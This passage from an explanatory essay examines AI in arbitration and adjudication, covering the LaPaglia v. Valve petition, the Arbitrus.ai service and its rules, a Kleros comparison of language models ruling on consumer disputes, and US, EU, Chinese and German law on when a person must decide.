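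LaPaglia alleged in his petition that Saydah had combined the claims without LaPaglia's consent, refused to hear relevant evidence, and outsourced his role to AI, according to the US District Court for the Southern District of California's *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025). To support the AI allegation, LaPaglia relied mainly on statements of fact in the award that he said appeared nowhere in the evidence. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a blog written mostly by law professors, reprinted this passage of the petition. According to the petition, the award attributed success with "horror elements" to Roblox, a children's game that has none. It also described a partnership between Sony and Microsoft, and competition for the Chinese market, without citing a source.

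The petition also included weaker evidence. A law clerk asked ChatGPT whether a person or an AI had written the paragraph on Roblox, and its answer pointed to AI. Chatbots can't reliably tell, so that answer adds almost no evidence. LaPaglia also alleged that Saydah had mentioned using AI to write articles and wanting to decide quickly because of a trip to the Galapagos Islands, according to Law360's *Consumer Wants Steam Award Axed, Says Arbitrator Used AI* (2025). Valve responded that the accusation of AI drafting rested on one paragraph of a 27-page award.

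Even the unsupported facts do not prove that an AI wrote them, because people also rely on things they half remember. But they would be a serious fault whoever wrote them, since neither side had a chance to answer a claim about Roblox that first appeared in the award. Party validation in the AI Arbitrator might not prevent this, because a new fact could enter during the issue analyses, after the parties' last comments. The arbitrator would then have to notice that the fact had no source in the file. The AI's draft is supposed to cite the record, which should make a missing source easier to spot.

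The petition also described an old case in which arbitrators had appointed other people to examine the accounts and vouchers, then adopted their conclusions without looking at the vouchers themselves. The court considered this sufficient reason to set the award aside. The petition quoted this account as part of an 1853 Virginia judgment, but it apparently came from an annotation that summarised other cases. If courts applied the same principle to AI, an arbitrator could let a machine read a long file but would have to look at the evidence behind its findings.

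On 9 December 2025 Judge Ruth Bermudez Montenegro dismissed the petition because the court had no jurisdiction. The Federal Arbitration Act, which governs how US courts enforce awards and set them aside, does not by itself give federal courts the power to hear such petitions. The petition must raise an issue of federal law, or the parties must come from different states and have more than $75,000 at stake. Montenegro had to consider the petition alone, not the competition claims behind it. The award was for zero dollars, and even triple damages would have been only $9,800.16.

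According to Valve, a Washington state court had already confirmed the award on 30 June 2025. In June 2026, the dismissal was still the latest event listed on Law360's case page, *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation*.

Most people who lose a small case under the AI Arbitrator face the same obstacle. If the bakery owner had to pay the builder $5,000 and suspected that the arbitrator had not read the draft, she would normally have to go to a state court, where her legal costs could easily exceed the award.

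Even a court with jurisdiction might decline to set an award aside. David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bloomberg Government that US courts can do so only for reasons such as bias, misconduct or an arbitrator's exceeding their powers, and that they generally cannot examine the reasoning. He doubted that an invented citation alone "would be enough". On that view, a US court might have upheld the Quebec award, unless it treated delegation itself as exceeding the arbitrator's powers.

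### California's proposed ban on delegation

California may settle part of the question by statute. Senate Bill 574 would prohibit arbitrators from delegating any part of their decision-making to generative AI, according to CalMatters' *SB 574*. It would also prohibit them from relying on AI-generated information from outside the record without first telling the parties. The second rule would cover the statement about Roblox, if an AI produced it. The state Senate approved the bill on 29 January 2026, and GovBuddy's *SB 574* still described it as a proposed law on 2 October.

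The effect on the AI Arbitrator would depend on what counts as "any part". Weighing evidence and recommending a result are parts of deciding in the ordinary sense, and a court that adopted that reading would stop the service in California even for parties who want it. If the ban covered only the final choice, the AAA could continue the service unchanged, because a person already makes that choice. A broad reading would also be open to challenge. Horton warned that a categorical state ban on AI in arbitration might conflict with the Federal Arbitration Act, which would then override it.

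## Arbitration by AI alone

Arbitrus.ai is a private service meant to replace the human arbitrator. Fortuna Arbitration, an American start-up, launched it on 3 February 2025, nine months before the AAA's AI Arbitrator. According to LawNext, a legal technology news site, the founders were the computer scientist Kenny McLaren, the lawyer Brian Potts and Kimo Gandall, then a law student at Harvard. The software decides the case, while people check some of its work and hear appeals on narrow grounds.

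### From a contract clause to an award

Most disputes are meant to reach Arbitrus through a clause that both sides accepted in an earlier contract. The model clause in the rules of Fortuna Arbitration (2025) sends any dispute arising from the contract to "Arbitrus.ai or other AI systems" that the company owns, licenses or operates. The parties give up their right to a trial and let the arbitrator decide whether the clause covers a particular dispute. By accepting the rules, they also give up any argument that using AI is unconscionable, meaning so unfair that a court should refuse to enforce it.

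Suppose the bakery owner and her web developer had put this clause in their contract. She files her claim online, and Arbitrus notifies the developer, who has seven days to answer. She may reply within another seven. The software can then order either side to produce documents, such as the server's log, and question both of them in a written "hearing". It has three days to rule and up to 30 days to issue an award. If the developer ignores the claim, he doesn't lose automatically, because the owner must still submit evidence. That is better than in Michigan, where silence had the effect of an admission.

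If every stage takes the time allowed, a ruling comes after about a month. According to Legaltech Hub, a directory of legal software, the process can take as little as seven days. The parties can't question each other's witnesses at the written hearing, but they can question them beforehand and upload a video.

*We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It* (Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren, 2025) explains how Judge.ai decides cases. The software converts the parties' submissions into data for several classification models, which are programs that sort cases into categories. Each model predicts one of four outcomes: the claimant wins, the respondent wins, each wins in part, or the case ends in dismissal or some other result. The software then picks the outcome by a weighted vote in which more accurate models count for more. A language model then writes an opinion explaining that outcome, citing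 cases that other software has retrieved.

The system therefore produces its reasons after the result. In the bakery's case, the classifiers could decide for the developer before any part of the system had stated when the files arrived or what "no rush" meant. The founders say that these models make the factual determinations, but a vote for one of four outcomes doesn't show which facts it was based on. A person taking over the ruling would have no findings to start from.

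People still confirm any ruling that ends a case early and review the first several decisions for a new client. They also check the sum awarded, because the founders do not trust language models with arithmetic. The founders expect to phase out human checks once the system has proved reliable, and eventually the appeals too. For now, a person signs each award "on behalf of Arbitrus.ai".

### Appeals that exclude the evidence

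A losing party can appeal to a committee at Fortuna, which may hear the case itself or appoint a human arbitrator. The party can argue that Arbitrus broke its own procedure, invented a fact or a legal case, applied irrelevant law, or cited a source unrelated to the point, but not that it misjudged real evidence. In the rules' example, a video shows someone with an obscured face breaking a vase. If Arbitrus accepts the video as sufficient proof against the respondent, the respondent has no ground of appeal, even though the whole dispute may be about who broke the vase.

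A successful appeal can lead to a corrected award or a retrial, but the committee can't reverse the decision on the merits. Arbitrus doesn't have to give reasons unless the parties request them in writing before the arbitrator is appointed or the arbitrator considers them appropriate. Without reasons, the loser would have little chance of discovering an invented fact. Once people stop reviewing each award before it is issued, *k*, the share of factual errors that a person catches, would be zero for errors in judging real evidence.

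### What it costs

| Amount claimed | Commercial case: filing fee + closing fee | Consumer case: filing fee + closing fee |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $75,000 | $2,500 + $2,500 | $225 + $225 |
| $75,000 to $150,000 | $5,000 + $5,000 | $1,500 + $500 |
| $150,000 to $500,000 | $10,000 + $5,000 | $2,500 + $1,000 |
| Over $500,000 | $10,000 + 1% of the claim, up to $250,000 | $5,000 + $5,000 |

The claimant pays the filing fee, and the loser normally pays the closing fee. The founders say the service cuts the average cost of resolving a dispute from $100,000 to a flat $10,000, according to Law360's *Founders Of 'AI Judge' Arbitrus On Arbitration Tech's Promise*. The published fees vary, however, and are high for small business disputes. The bakery owner would pay $2,500 to file a claim that might bring her $1,000, unless the award shifted the cost to the developer or Fortuna gave her a discount. The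 company could lower its prices, since the founders put the computing cost of ten to twenty pages of opinion at about $10.

### The founders' test

Gandall and colleagues tested Arbitrus on 100 hypothetical disputes. A language model wrote short briefs for both sides, and Arbitrus issued an opinion on each pair. Human researchers then graded every opinion for hallucinations (facts, cases or concepts that do not exist), completeness (whether it resolved the issue) and groundedness (whether it cited relevant law). They found no hallucinations, no incomplete opinions and two opinions with ungrounded sources. Respondents won 66 of the cases.

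A sample of 100 cases is small even for what the researchers measured, since a system that hallucinated in 3% of cases would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of a perfect score. The founders add that the human check at the end of the real process would catch ungrounded citations like the two in the test, but that check is among those they plan to phase out.

A greater problem is that nobody graded whether the right side won. An opinion could get full marks while accepting a false account of the facts, and the published excerpts suggest that weak reasoning about evidence also passed. In one case, a builder claimed $180,000 and the client said the work was poor. Arbitrus relied on a precedent that, as Arbitrus itself described it, called for further proceedings when questions about the quality of the work were unresolved. It then treated the unresolved questions as a reason to rule for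 the builder. In another case, an insurer asked a woman for a new proof of income, and she sent it three days later and heard nothing more. Arbitrus ruled against her for failing to complete her application, but ended its opinion by suggesting that the insurer's refusal "may not be entirely justified".

A model had made up both sides' stories, so these disputes had no true facts behind them. The builder's work was neither good nor bad, and nobody could say whether Arbitrus had judged it correctly. The briefs also contained everything the system needed, whereas in a real dispute a party may hide a document or alter a log. The founders recognise the problem and suggest that a later study stage a real event, such as one person hitting another, and give the system testimony about it. Such a study could estimate *f*, the rate of decisive factual errors, which the test on 100 scenarios could not.

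Evidence from real cases is also missing. Stanford CodeX's *Fortuna-Insights*, a directory entry on Arbitrus's parent company, still listed the company as active in July 2026, with $210,000 in total funding. Legaltech Hub lists the product too, but neither entry shows that Arbitrus has decided a real dispute. No reported court decision enforcing or rejecting one of its awards has come to light.

### Different models, different winners

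Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, sends some of its customer disputes to Kleros, an online service in which randomly selected members of the public act as jurors. The disputes concern unauthorised withdrawals, failed transfers and card charges. In Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, three people from Kleros describe giving 99 of these cases to language models, with the same decision rules the jurors had received.

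OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the consumer in three cases and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in 14. The human jurors' results were closer to Claude's, but the article gives no exact figure. The researchers then ran the cases through the next version, Claude Opus 4.8, which reached the same result in 88 of them. Of the other 11, ten changed from the consumer to Lemon and one changed the other way, which left consumers with five wins.

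The two versions agreed in 88 of 99 cases, but agreement is a poor measure when one side nearly always wins. A program that always ruled for Lemon would have agreed with Opus 4.7 in 85 cases. It is more informative that only four of the 14 consumers who won under Opus 4.7 also won under the newer version. The article reports no repeat runs of the same version, so some of the changes could be due to chance. However, ten of the 11 changes favored Lemon, and chance alone would produce a split that lopsided only about 1% of the time.

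One dispute was over a charge of about $60 on a card that the customer had not used since 2022. Lemon produced no authentication record linking him to the payment. Opus 4.7 treated this as strong evidence of fraud and ruled for the customer. Opus 4.8 agreed that Lemon's defence was weak but held that the customer still had to prove his case and had not done so. The two versions disagreed mainly about who should lose when nobody can tell what happened, which is a question of law, as it was in the Horizon cases.

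The people who run a scheme could remove some of this variation by deciding in advance who bears the burden of proof. A rule that Lemon must produce an authentication record for any charge a customer disputes would probably have led both versions to the same result. It would also put the burden on the party better able to keep the record.

### A party who did not choose the model

A company with thousands of old disputes could run them through every available model and name the most favourable one in its contracts. By choosing ChatGPT 5.5 over Opus 4.7, Lemon would have cut its losses in the sample from 14 to three. A customer has no old cases to test and accepts the contract before any dispute arises. If they lose, they can't tell whether it was because of their evidence or because of the model.

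The model can also change after both sides have signed. The standard Arbitrus clause names no model, and Gandall and colleagues say that the models may change with the cost of running them. A customer who signed in January could have their case decided in June by a system that treats gaps in the evidence differently, although nobody intended to disadvantage them.

The Kleros team proposes remedies from ordinary arbitration, such as lists of approved models, disclosure of the version used, and a right to challenge a model. It also suggests panels of several models, which are affordable because each model costs so little. A panel helps if its members err in different directions, but these three all ruled mostly for Lemon. If they had voted as a panel, the consumer would have won between four and seven cases, depending on how many of the three cases won under ChatGPT were also won under Claude.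 That is at most half as many as under Opus 4.7 alone. The comparison shows that adding models need not bring the results closer to those of people, but not which result was right, because the jurors could have been too generous to consumers.

Kleros's business depends on panels of human jurors, so its staff have an interest in showing that a single model is unreliable. But they have published their data, so others can check the counts.

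### Whether the law requires a person

In the United States, the value of an Arbitrus award depends largely on whether the Federal Arbitration Act (FAA) covers it. The Act makes a written agreement to settle a dispute "by arbitration" enforceable unless there are grounds that would defeat any contract. Horton (2024) argues in *Forced Robot Arbitration* that "arbitration" must mean what it meant when Congress passed the Act in 1925. From the Act's text, structure and history, he concludes that it meant a decision by a "person". On this reading, an agreement to accept a decision by software would fall outside the Act.

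State law would govern such an agreement, and each state could decide whether to enforce it. This would be a large change, because the US Supreme Court has held that the FAA overrides state laws that treat arbitration clauses worse than other contracts. On Horton's reading, a state could ban a fully automated service without conflicting with the FAA. A broad ban like the one proposed in California could conflict with it only over services in which a person is the arbitrator.

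In a state with no special law, a court would probably begin with ordinary contract law. It might well hold two companies to their promise to accept the software's answer. But the winner could not rely on the FAA to turn the award into a court judgment, and the Act's strict limits on court review would not protect the award.

*The Silicon Arbiter* (Evans, 2026) also concludes that the FAA as now written does not allow courts to enforce awards made without human involvement. The opposing view is that the Act's references to a person might reflect only that no other kind of arbitrator existed in 1925. The law professor Amy Schmitz told Bloomberg Government that nobody at the time was thinking of robot arbitrators, and the Act basically tells courts to enforce agreements according to their terms. She still considers enforcement questionable if no human signs off on the award.

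A person signs Arbitrus awards. This might satisfy a court that asks only whether a person approved the result, particularly if the signer had read the file. It probably would not satisfy a court that follows Horton and asks who conducted the adjudication, because Fortuna's rules assign that work to the software.

### The founders' case for consent

Gandall and colleagues rely on the FAA, which provides that arbitration agreements "shall be valid, irrevocable, and enforceable". In their view, the main obstacle is unconscionability, which can concern either how the parties made the contract or what it contains. They leave problems with how the contract was made to the parties, who must be open with each other about the risks of automated arbitration. As for its contents, they argue that an arbitration clause is unfair only if the arbitrator is not neutral. Human arbitrators may favour a company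 that could hire them again, whereas software has no shares in the company and nothing to gain from future work. If someone programmed it to let the company win, this would be visible in the code.

This reply does not account for all the ways a bias could arise. Opus 4.8 ruled for Lemon more often than Opus 4.7 did, but probably nobody wrote an instruction to favour exchanges, so searching the code for one would find nothing. To detect the difference, someone would have to run the same cases through both versions, as the Kleros team did. Fortuna also needs repeat business, even if its software does not, and the company chooses the models. Its rules prevent parties from calling the company or its staff as witnesses in court, so a party who suspected a bias would find it hard to investigate.

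The rules also allow Fortuna to sell predictions of how Arbitrus might rule, as long as the buyer asks before anyone files the case. The founders had considered whether a private answer to one party would make the arbitrator partial, and they proposed notifying everyone bound by the contract. The rules omit that safeguard, presume that both sides have bought predictions, and require neither to disclose it. An insurer could use the predictions to learn which claims it can safely refuse, while few policyholders would know that the service exists.

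The case for consent is strongest when both parties are businesses with lawyers, because they can ask which model will decide, test it and negotiate the clause. If they prefer a fast, cheap decision to a careful one, a court has little reason to protect them from their choice. Even then, Fortuna's blanket waiver of unfairness arguments adds little, because a court could treat the waiver itself as an unfair term.

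### Consumers and workers

Most people who accept arbitration clauses do not negotiate them. Horton cites research that found such clauses in the consumer contracts of 81% of Fortune 100 companies, and an estimate that they cover 60 million non-union American workers. He expects automated arbitration to spread first under these consumer and employment contracts. Arbitrators often give no reasons anyway, so a system that cannot give reasons for its decisions would be less unusual there than in court. Prediction software also works best on simple, common disputes such as debt collection. Companies also want a cheaper defence against mass arbitration, in which lawyers file thousands of individual claims at once and the company owes fees on each.

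Horton's other example of a suitable dispute is whether a company has misclassified a worker as an independent contractor. These cases may be easy to predict, but they raise mixed questions of fact and law, and a person's livelihood can depend on the answer. A system that predicts the usual result will serve a worker badly if their arrangement is unusual in a way that matters.

Cheap arbitration could in principle help people whose claims are now too small to pursue. Consumer cases at the AAA took 255 days on average and cost about $4,000 in fees, according to research that Horton describes. AT&T, with as many as 165 million customers, faced fewer than 100 arbitrations a year between 2010 and 2019. But companies typically pay the arbitrator, so they would keep much of the saving. The Lemon customer would have had to pay $225 at Arbitrus's standard consumer rate to contest a $60 charge.

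The founders concede that big companies don't bargain with consumers, and that they have no real answer to this objection. They write that arbitration is largely designed so that the consumer loses, and that "With Arbitrus.ai, you just lose faster and more transparently." The speed is plausible, but rules that allow awards without reasons and predictions sold in private do not support the claim of transparency.

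Consent would mean more if consumers or workers gave it after the dispute arose, when they knew what was at stake and could ask which model would decide. If Horton is right about the FAA, a state could require consent after the dispute for standard contracts and still let businesses agree in advance. Fortuna's rules already allow parties to agree after a dispute arises, but Fortuna charges them a "significantly higher administrative fee" if they have not paid the standard contract fee.

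## European law on when a person must decide

In the United States, the main legal question about an AI-only award is whether a court will enforce it. European Union law restricts some automated decisions before they are made. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data, limits decisions in which no person takes part. The AI Act regulates software that helps a judge or arbitrator decide.

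### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An order to repay $1,000 has legal effects. Only human beings have this right, so the freelance developer in the bakery dispute could rely on it, but a web-design company could not.

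The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person objects. It has three exceptions, for automated decisions that are necessary for a contract between the organisation and the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. A European benefits agency that ran a program like Michigan's MiDAS would therefore need a law that authorised the program and gave claimants those rights.

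Human intervention must be more than a superficial second look. PANELFIT's *Right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller*, which draws on advice from the EU's data protection authorities, explains that the reviewer must have the authority and ability to change the decision. The reviewer should also assess all the relevant data, including anything new the person submits. An appeal at Arbitrus would fail this test because its committee can't reverse a decision on the merits.

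Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, argues that the right to contest a decision is more than a right to human intervention, and that designers should build systems whose results people can contest. If the developer learns only that a person has confirmed the machine's finding about the order form, he has had human intervention but still does not know which inference to contest.

### The SCHUFA judgment

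*OQ v Land Hessen* is usually called *SCHUFA*, after a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A woman identified only as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA sent the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and demanded that it erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers, rather than SCHUFA itself, made the decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She went to court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

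The CJEU held that SCHUFA's credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that "decision" is broad enough to include the result of a calculation, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refused a loan to a consumer with a low score, so the score also affected people significantly.

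The court also worried about a gap in protection. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to provide that information, and the bank generally could not, because it did not know how the score worked.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that the holding depends on the finding about how banks used the score, so a score that lenders often ignored might not be a decision. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* takes the judgment to mean that human involvement at the bank made no difference where staff nearly always followed the score. This fairly describes the outcome, but the CJEU did not say how much human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22. Because it treated the score as the decision, it did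 not need to examine what the bank's staff did. It left the Wiesbaden court to determine whether German law authorised the scoring.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU explained what information people can demand. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula alone was not enough. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation. Such an explanation would have been far more useful to a subpostmaster or a Michigan claimant than the figure alone.

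### From a credit score to a finding of fact

Suppose a tribunal sends the bakery file to an outside company, whose software finds the facts, and a human adjudicator then rules. If the adjudicator adopts the findings in almost every case and they determine the outcome, the SCHUFA reasoning suggests that the findings are themselves automated decisions. The scheme would then have to fall within one of the three exceptions, even though a person signs every ruling.

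This goes beyond what the CJEU held. A credit score predicts how a person will behave, whereas the finding that files arrived at 23:40 on 9 March describes a past event. The introduction to the GDPR refers to decisions "evaluating personal aspects" of someone, which fits a finding that a claimant was dishonest better than a finding about a server log. But Article 22 itself contains no such limit, so a court could decide either way.

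A finding of fact can also leave much more undecided than a low credit score does. For example, a list of the phones that lost orders does not settle whether the site was of professional quality. The gap in protection may be smaller too. An adjudicator who has the log can explain the finding to the parties, whereas OQ's lender could not explain her score. If the tribunal runs its own software, the organisation that makes the decision can also find out how the machine reached its findings.

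The hardest part would be showing that an adjudicator draws strongly on the machine. In the example used earlier, the machine gets a decisive fact wrong in 10% of cases. An adjudicator who never checks adopts 100% of its findings, one who catches half of the errors adopts 95%, and one who catches them all adopts 90%. If the machine is wrong in only 2% of cases, even an adjudicator who catches every error adopts 98%. A high rate of adoption can therefore mean that adjudicators are not checking or that the machine is rarely wrong. A low rate more clearly suggests that they do not draw strongly on the machine. The judge in Dane County, for example, often departed from the risk tool's recommendation, so the recommendation would probably not count as the decision.

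To defend its scheme, a tribunal would need evidence of what its adjudicators do when a finding is wrong, which the test with planted errors would provide.

### How the AI Act classifies court software

The AI Act classifies certain uses of AI as high-risk, which allows them but imposes requirements such as human oversight. One such use is helping a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a concrete set of facts. Using AI in the same way in arbitration or another out-of-court procedure is also high-risk if the outcome has legal effects for the parties. Mediation that ends in a voluntary agreement is normally not covered by this category.

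According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system that finds facts for a human judge is high-risk even if it does not apply the law. Its provider cannot avoid this classification merely by requiring a person to take part. The AI Arbitrator would probably be high-risk if European parties used it, because it analyses the evidence and drafts a binding award.

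The Act exempts a system that performs only a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has completed, detects patterns in past decisions, or prepares for an assessment. No exemption applies if the system profiles people. Preparation can include giving a judge general information, such as the relevant legal provisions, but not evaluating the case or recommending a result.

| What the software does | Draft classification |
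|---|---|
| Transcribes a hearing | Outside the category |
| Builds a chronology from the evidence without evaluating it | Outside the category |
| Extracts facts from claims and groups similar cases, and does nothing else | Exempt as preparation |
| Compares a judge's finished draft with the file and lists factual questions it missed | Exempt as an improvement to human work |
| Suggests how precedents apply to the facts of a case | High-risk |
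| Drafts decisions in small claims | High-risk |

A provider can't avoid the rules by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts. If one component extracts facts, another finds similar cases and a third suggests text for the decision, the Commission would assess them together. Drafting small-claims decisions is also high-risk, whatever the sum at stake.

The Commission's treatment of chronologies is less convincing because it assumes that software can organise facts without interpreting them. That is true only when the documents are clear and consistent. To place the bakery's upload on a timeline, a program has to read "9/3" in the log as a date in March or September and apply a time zone, and either choice can change the deduction for delay.

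The category also leaves out software that a party uses to prepare its own case. A court-appointed expert may be acting on the court's behalf, but an expert hired by a party is not. A modern AI version of Horizon would therefore fall outside this part of the Act, because the Post Office was a party to the prosecutions, though another category might cover it.

These guidelines are not binding. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports that the consultation closed on 23 July 2026 and that the Commission expected to publish a final version by the end of the year.

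### Oversight, and when it starts

Recital 61, in the introductory part of the AI Act, says that in courts "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals guide the interpretation of an EU law but do not create duties on their own, so this one does not by itself ban AI judges. Because it refers only to the final decision, a judge who ruled on machine findings without reading the evidence would arguably satisfy it. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, however, a court would still ask who had really decided.

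Article 14 contains the binding duty, which requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits and disregard or reverse their output. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, though, since the radiologists described earlier misused the machine's predictions even though they did not over-trust it. Article 14 does not require a court to measure *k*, the share of machine errors that its judges catch.

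Article 86 of the Act gives people affected by a decision a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in it. The right applies even when a person made the decision, so it could help a party whose case falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

None of the high-risk duties applies to court software yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. Systems already on the market before the new date have a further grace period, which ends on 2 August 2030 for those intended for public authorities, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. A court that buys a fact-finding system in 2027 might therefore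 use it for almost three years before the duties apply, unless the provider significantly changes its design.

### Human review on request in consumer disputes

The strongest European right to a human decision may be in a lesser-known law, *Directive (EU) 2025/2647 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which covers bodies that settle disputes between consumers and traders out of court. If such a body uses automated means in its decision-making, it must tell both parties in advance, and either party may have a person review the outcome. The reviewer must have the expertise, independence and impartiality that the law already requires of people who handle these disputes.

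Unlike Article 22, this right does not require a solely automated decision. It applies if software influenced the outcome or the choice to accept the case, so nobody has to prove that an adjudicator merely followed the machine. It also covers simple programs that are not AI. The directive excludes purely administrative or technical tasks, and this exclusion could cause the same arguments as chronologies do under the AI Act.

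A right to review matters more when it costs little to use. The directive's introduction says that these procedures should preferably be free for consumers and should cost no more than a nominal fee. Someone who lost $50 through a small factual error might ask for a review, although they would still need to notice the error. The directive entered into force on 19 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, but member states have a grace period to apply it.

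### China's rule that AI may only assist

China's Supreme People's Court reached a similar position on final decisions in an opinion of December 2022. Under the opinion, AI may not replace a judge in deciding a case, however far the technology advances. Its output is only for reference, and the judge remains responsible for the judgment. Users may also decline the AI's help or stop using it at any time. This clearly protects a judge who prefers to work without AI, but it is less clear whether a party can stop the judge from using it.

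The same opinion encourages courts to use AI widely, including to review evidence, find similar cases and draft documents. It also supports software that warns when a judgment departs from those in similar cases. Such a warning could reveal a careless ruling. But a judge who expects to explain every departure has a reason to follow the usual result, even when the case differs in a way that matters. A rule that only judges may decide does not by itself protect them from that pressure.

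### What a human ruling is worth

One argument for having a person make the ruling is that judges are accountable, since they can be questioned on appeal and, in serious cases, removed. The judges who sentenced subpostmasters were accountable in this way, but that did not help the defendants because nobody in court could see Fujitsu's error logs. An institution can also answer for its software by correcting its mistakes and paying for them, as Michigan's agency eventually did. Accountability therefore requires someone who must answer for errors and can discover them, but not necessarily a human ruling in every case.

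The lawyer Thomas Helbing writes in *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* that Article 22 protects people from becoming "the mere object of a machine decision". This argument from dignity does not depend on whether people or machines make fewer mistakes. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson made the related argument that those who judge should themselves be open to judgment, because a judge who could one day stand in the defendant's place knows what the decision means. This reasoning is strong when someone may go to prison or lose a child, but much weaker when the question is whether eight days at $50 a day comes to $400.

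People also want to be heard by someone who can understand an explanation that doesn't fit on a form. A language model can read such an explanation too, and in a documents-only case the parties never meet the adjudicator anyway. But a machine can't offer another person's attention, which some parties value even when they lose.

Aziz Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), examined arguments from accuracy, participation and reason-giving and concluded that none justified a general right to a human decision. He proposed a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. Such a right would suit someone who cares mainly about the right result, but they would need evidence that the machine was well calibrated. Neither the American Arbitration Association nor Fortuna has published error rates from cases whose true facts are known.

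The most practical objection to a human ruling is that many people will never get one. If human arbitration cost the bakery owner $1,500, she would give up a claim worth $1,000 and get no decision at all. Suppose instead that a machine ruling cost her $50 and was right 85% of the time, and that she received nothing when it was wrong. Bringing the claim would then be worth $800 to her on average.

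This objection is much weaker when an institution accuses someone. If Michigan's agency had needed a human decision on each suspected fraud and been unable to afford it, tens of thousands of people would have kept their benefits and reputations, and some real frauds would have gone unpunished. Cheap decisions help people who ask for something, such as a refund or a benefit, but they also make it cheap to accuse people. A law could therefore reasonably let a machine grant a benefit claim at once but require a person to rule before an agency demands money back or imposes a penalty.

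Disputes between private parties are harder to divide in this way, because one party has to provide the other's remedy. The developer would bear the cost if the machine wrongly ordered a refund. But he holds the owner's $4,000 while the case is pending, so a slow human procedure benefits him even if he eventually loses.

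## Official rules for choosing the mode in Germany and Canada

Germany and Canada have written rules on when a public agency may let a machine decide about someone. They mostly govern first decisions, such as a tax assessment or a benefit award, in which an agency deals with one person and no opposing party. A dispute between two parties is different because one party's choice affects the other. A bakery owner who insisted on a human adjudicator would also make her developer wait. The rules are still useful here because governments fixed them in advance and apply them to very large numbers of people, so they had to specify which cases go to a person.

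### Decisions that leave the official no choice

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act took effect on 1 January 2017, according to Ludwigs and Velling. It allows a machine to issue an administrative act (a binding official decision in an individual case) entirely by itself. A legal provision must permit this, and there must be neither discretion nor a margin of judgment, according to the text in Lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*. Most German states have since adopted the section, according to Guckelberger's *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen* (2024).

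An official has discretion when the law leaves open what to do once the facts are clear, for example when an authority "may" close a restaurant that broke hygiene rules. A margin of judgment applies earlier, when the official decides whether the facts meet the legal test. Courts accept the official's answer within that margin, as they largely do with examiners' marks.

The first condition means lawmakers have to approve automation field by field. For example, Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* lets public broadcasters issue broadcasting fee notices automatically and repeats the condition that there be no discretion or margin of judgment.

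The second condition is a rough substitute for a test of novelty. If the law fixes the result for every set of facts, lawmakers have already answered the legal question, and later cases need no more thought than the first. If the law leaves a choice, a case may involve a circumstance that nobody has yet weighed. The condition is also more practical than testing for novelty directly, because a lawyer can read a statute once, before anyone writes the software, but nobody can predict which cases will be unusual.

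But even a rule that leaves no discretion may have to be applied to facts that its drafters did not foresee. German households owe the broadcasting fee once per dwelling. Suppose a couple buys two neighbouring flats and removes the wall between them, but both flats keep their own entries in the register. The software sends two notices. An official would have no discretion over the fee either, but would have to decide whether this is one dwelling or two, perhaps without an earlier decision that settles the question. Section 24 of the same Act requires an agency that uses automatic systems to take account of important facts that a party reports and that the automatic procedure would not find, but this helps the couple only if they know that the missing wall matters.

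The condition also does not rule out automating some decisions that depend on vague wording. German trade law requires authorities to stop an "unreliable" person from running a business. Applying that word takes judgment in the ordinary sense, but the official has no margin of judgment in the technical sense, because the courts decide for themselves what the word means and whether it fits the trader. Only the first condition, that a law must permit automation, keeps a machine from making that decision.

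In other cases section 35a requires a person for no good reason. For example, an authority might have discretion to waive a €5 late fee and have waived it for every first-time offender for ten years. The next such case would raise nothing new, but a machine still could not decide it alone. Lawmakers could instead ban automation only where special circumstances might matter, but agencies would then have to check each case for those circumstances.

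A decision that involves no discretion may still rest on unreliable facts. Whether a benefit claimant meant to deceive the agency is a question of fact, so a finding of intent involves no discretion. German lawmakers could therefore have authorised a program like Michigan's MiDAS without breaching the second condition, though the GDPR would have required the authorising law to include suitable safeguards for claimants.

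### How a tax return reaches an official

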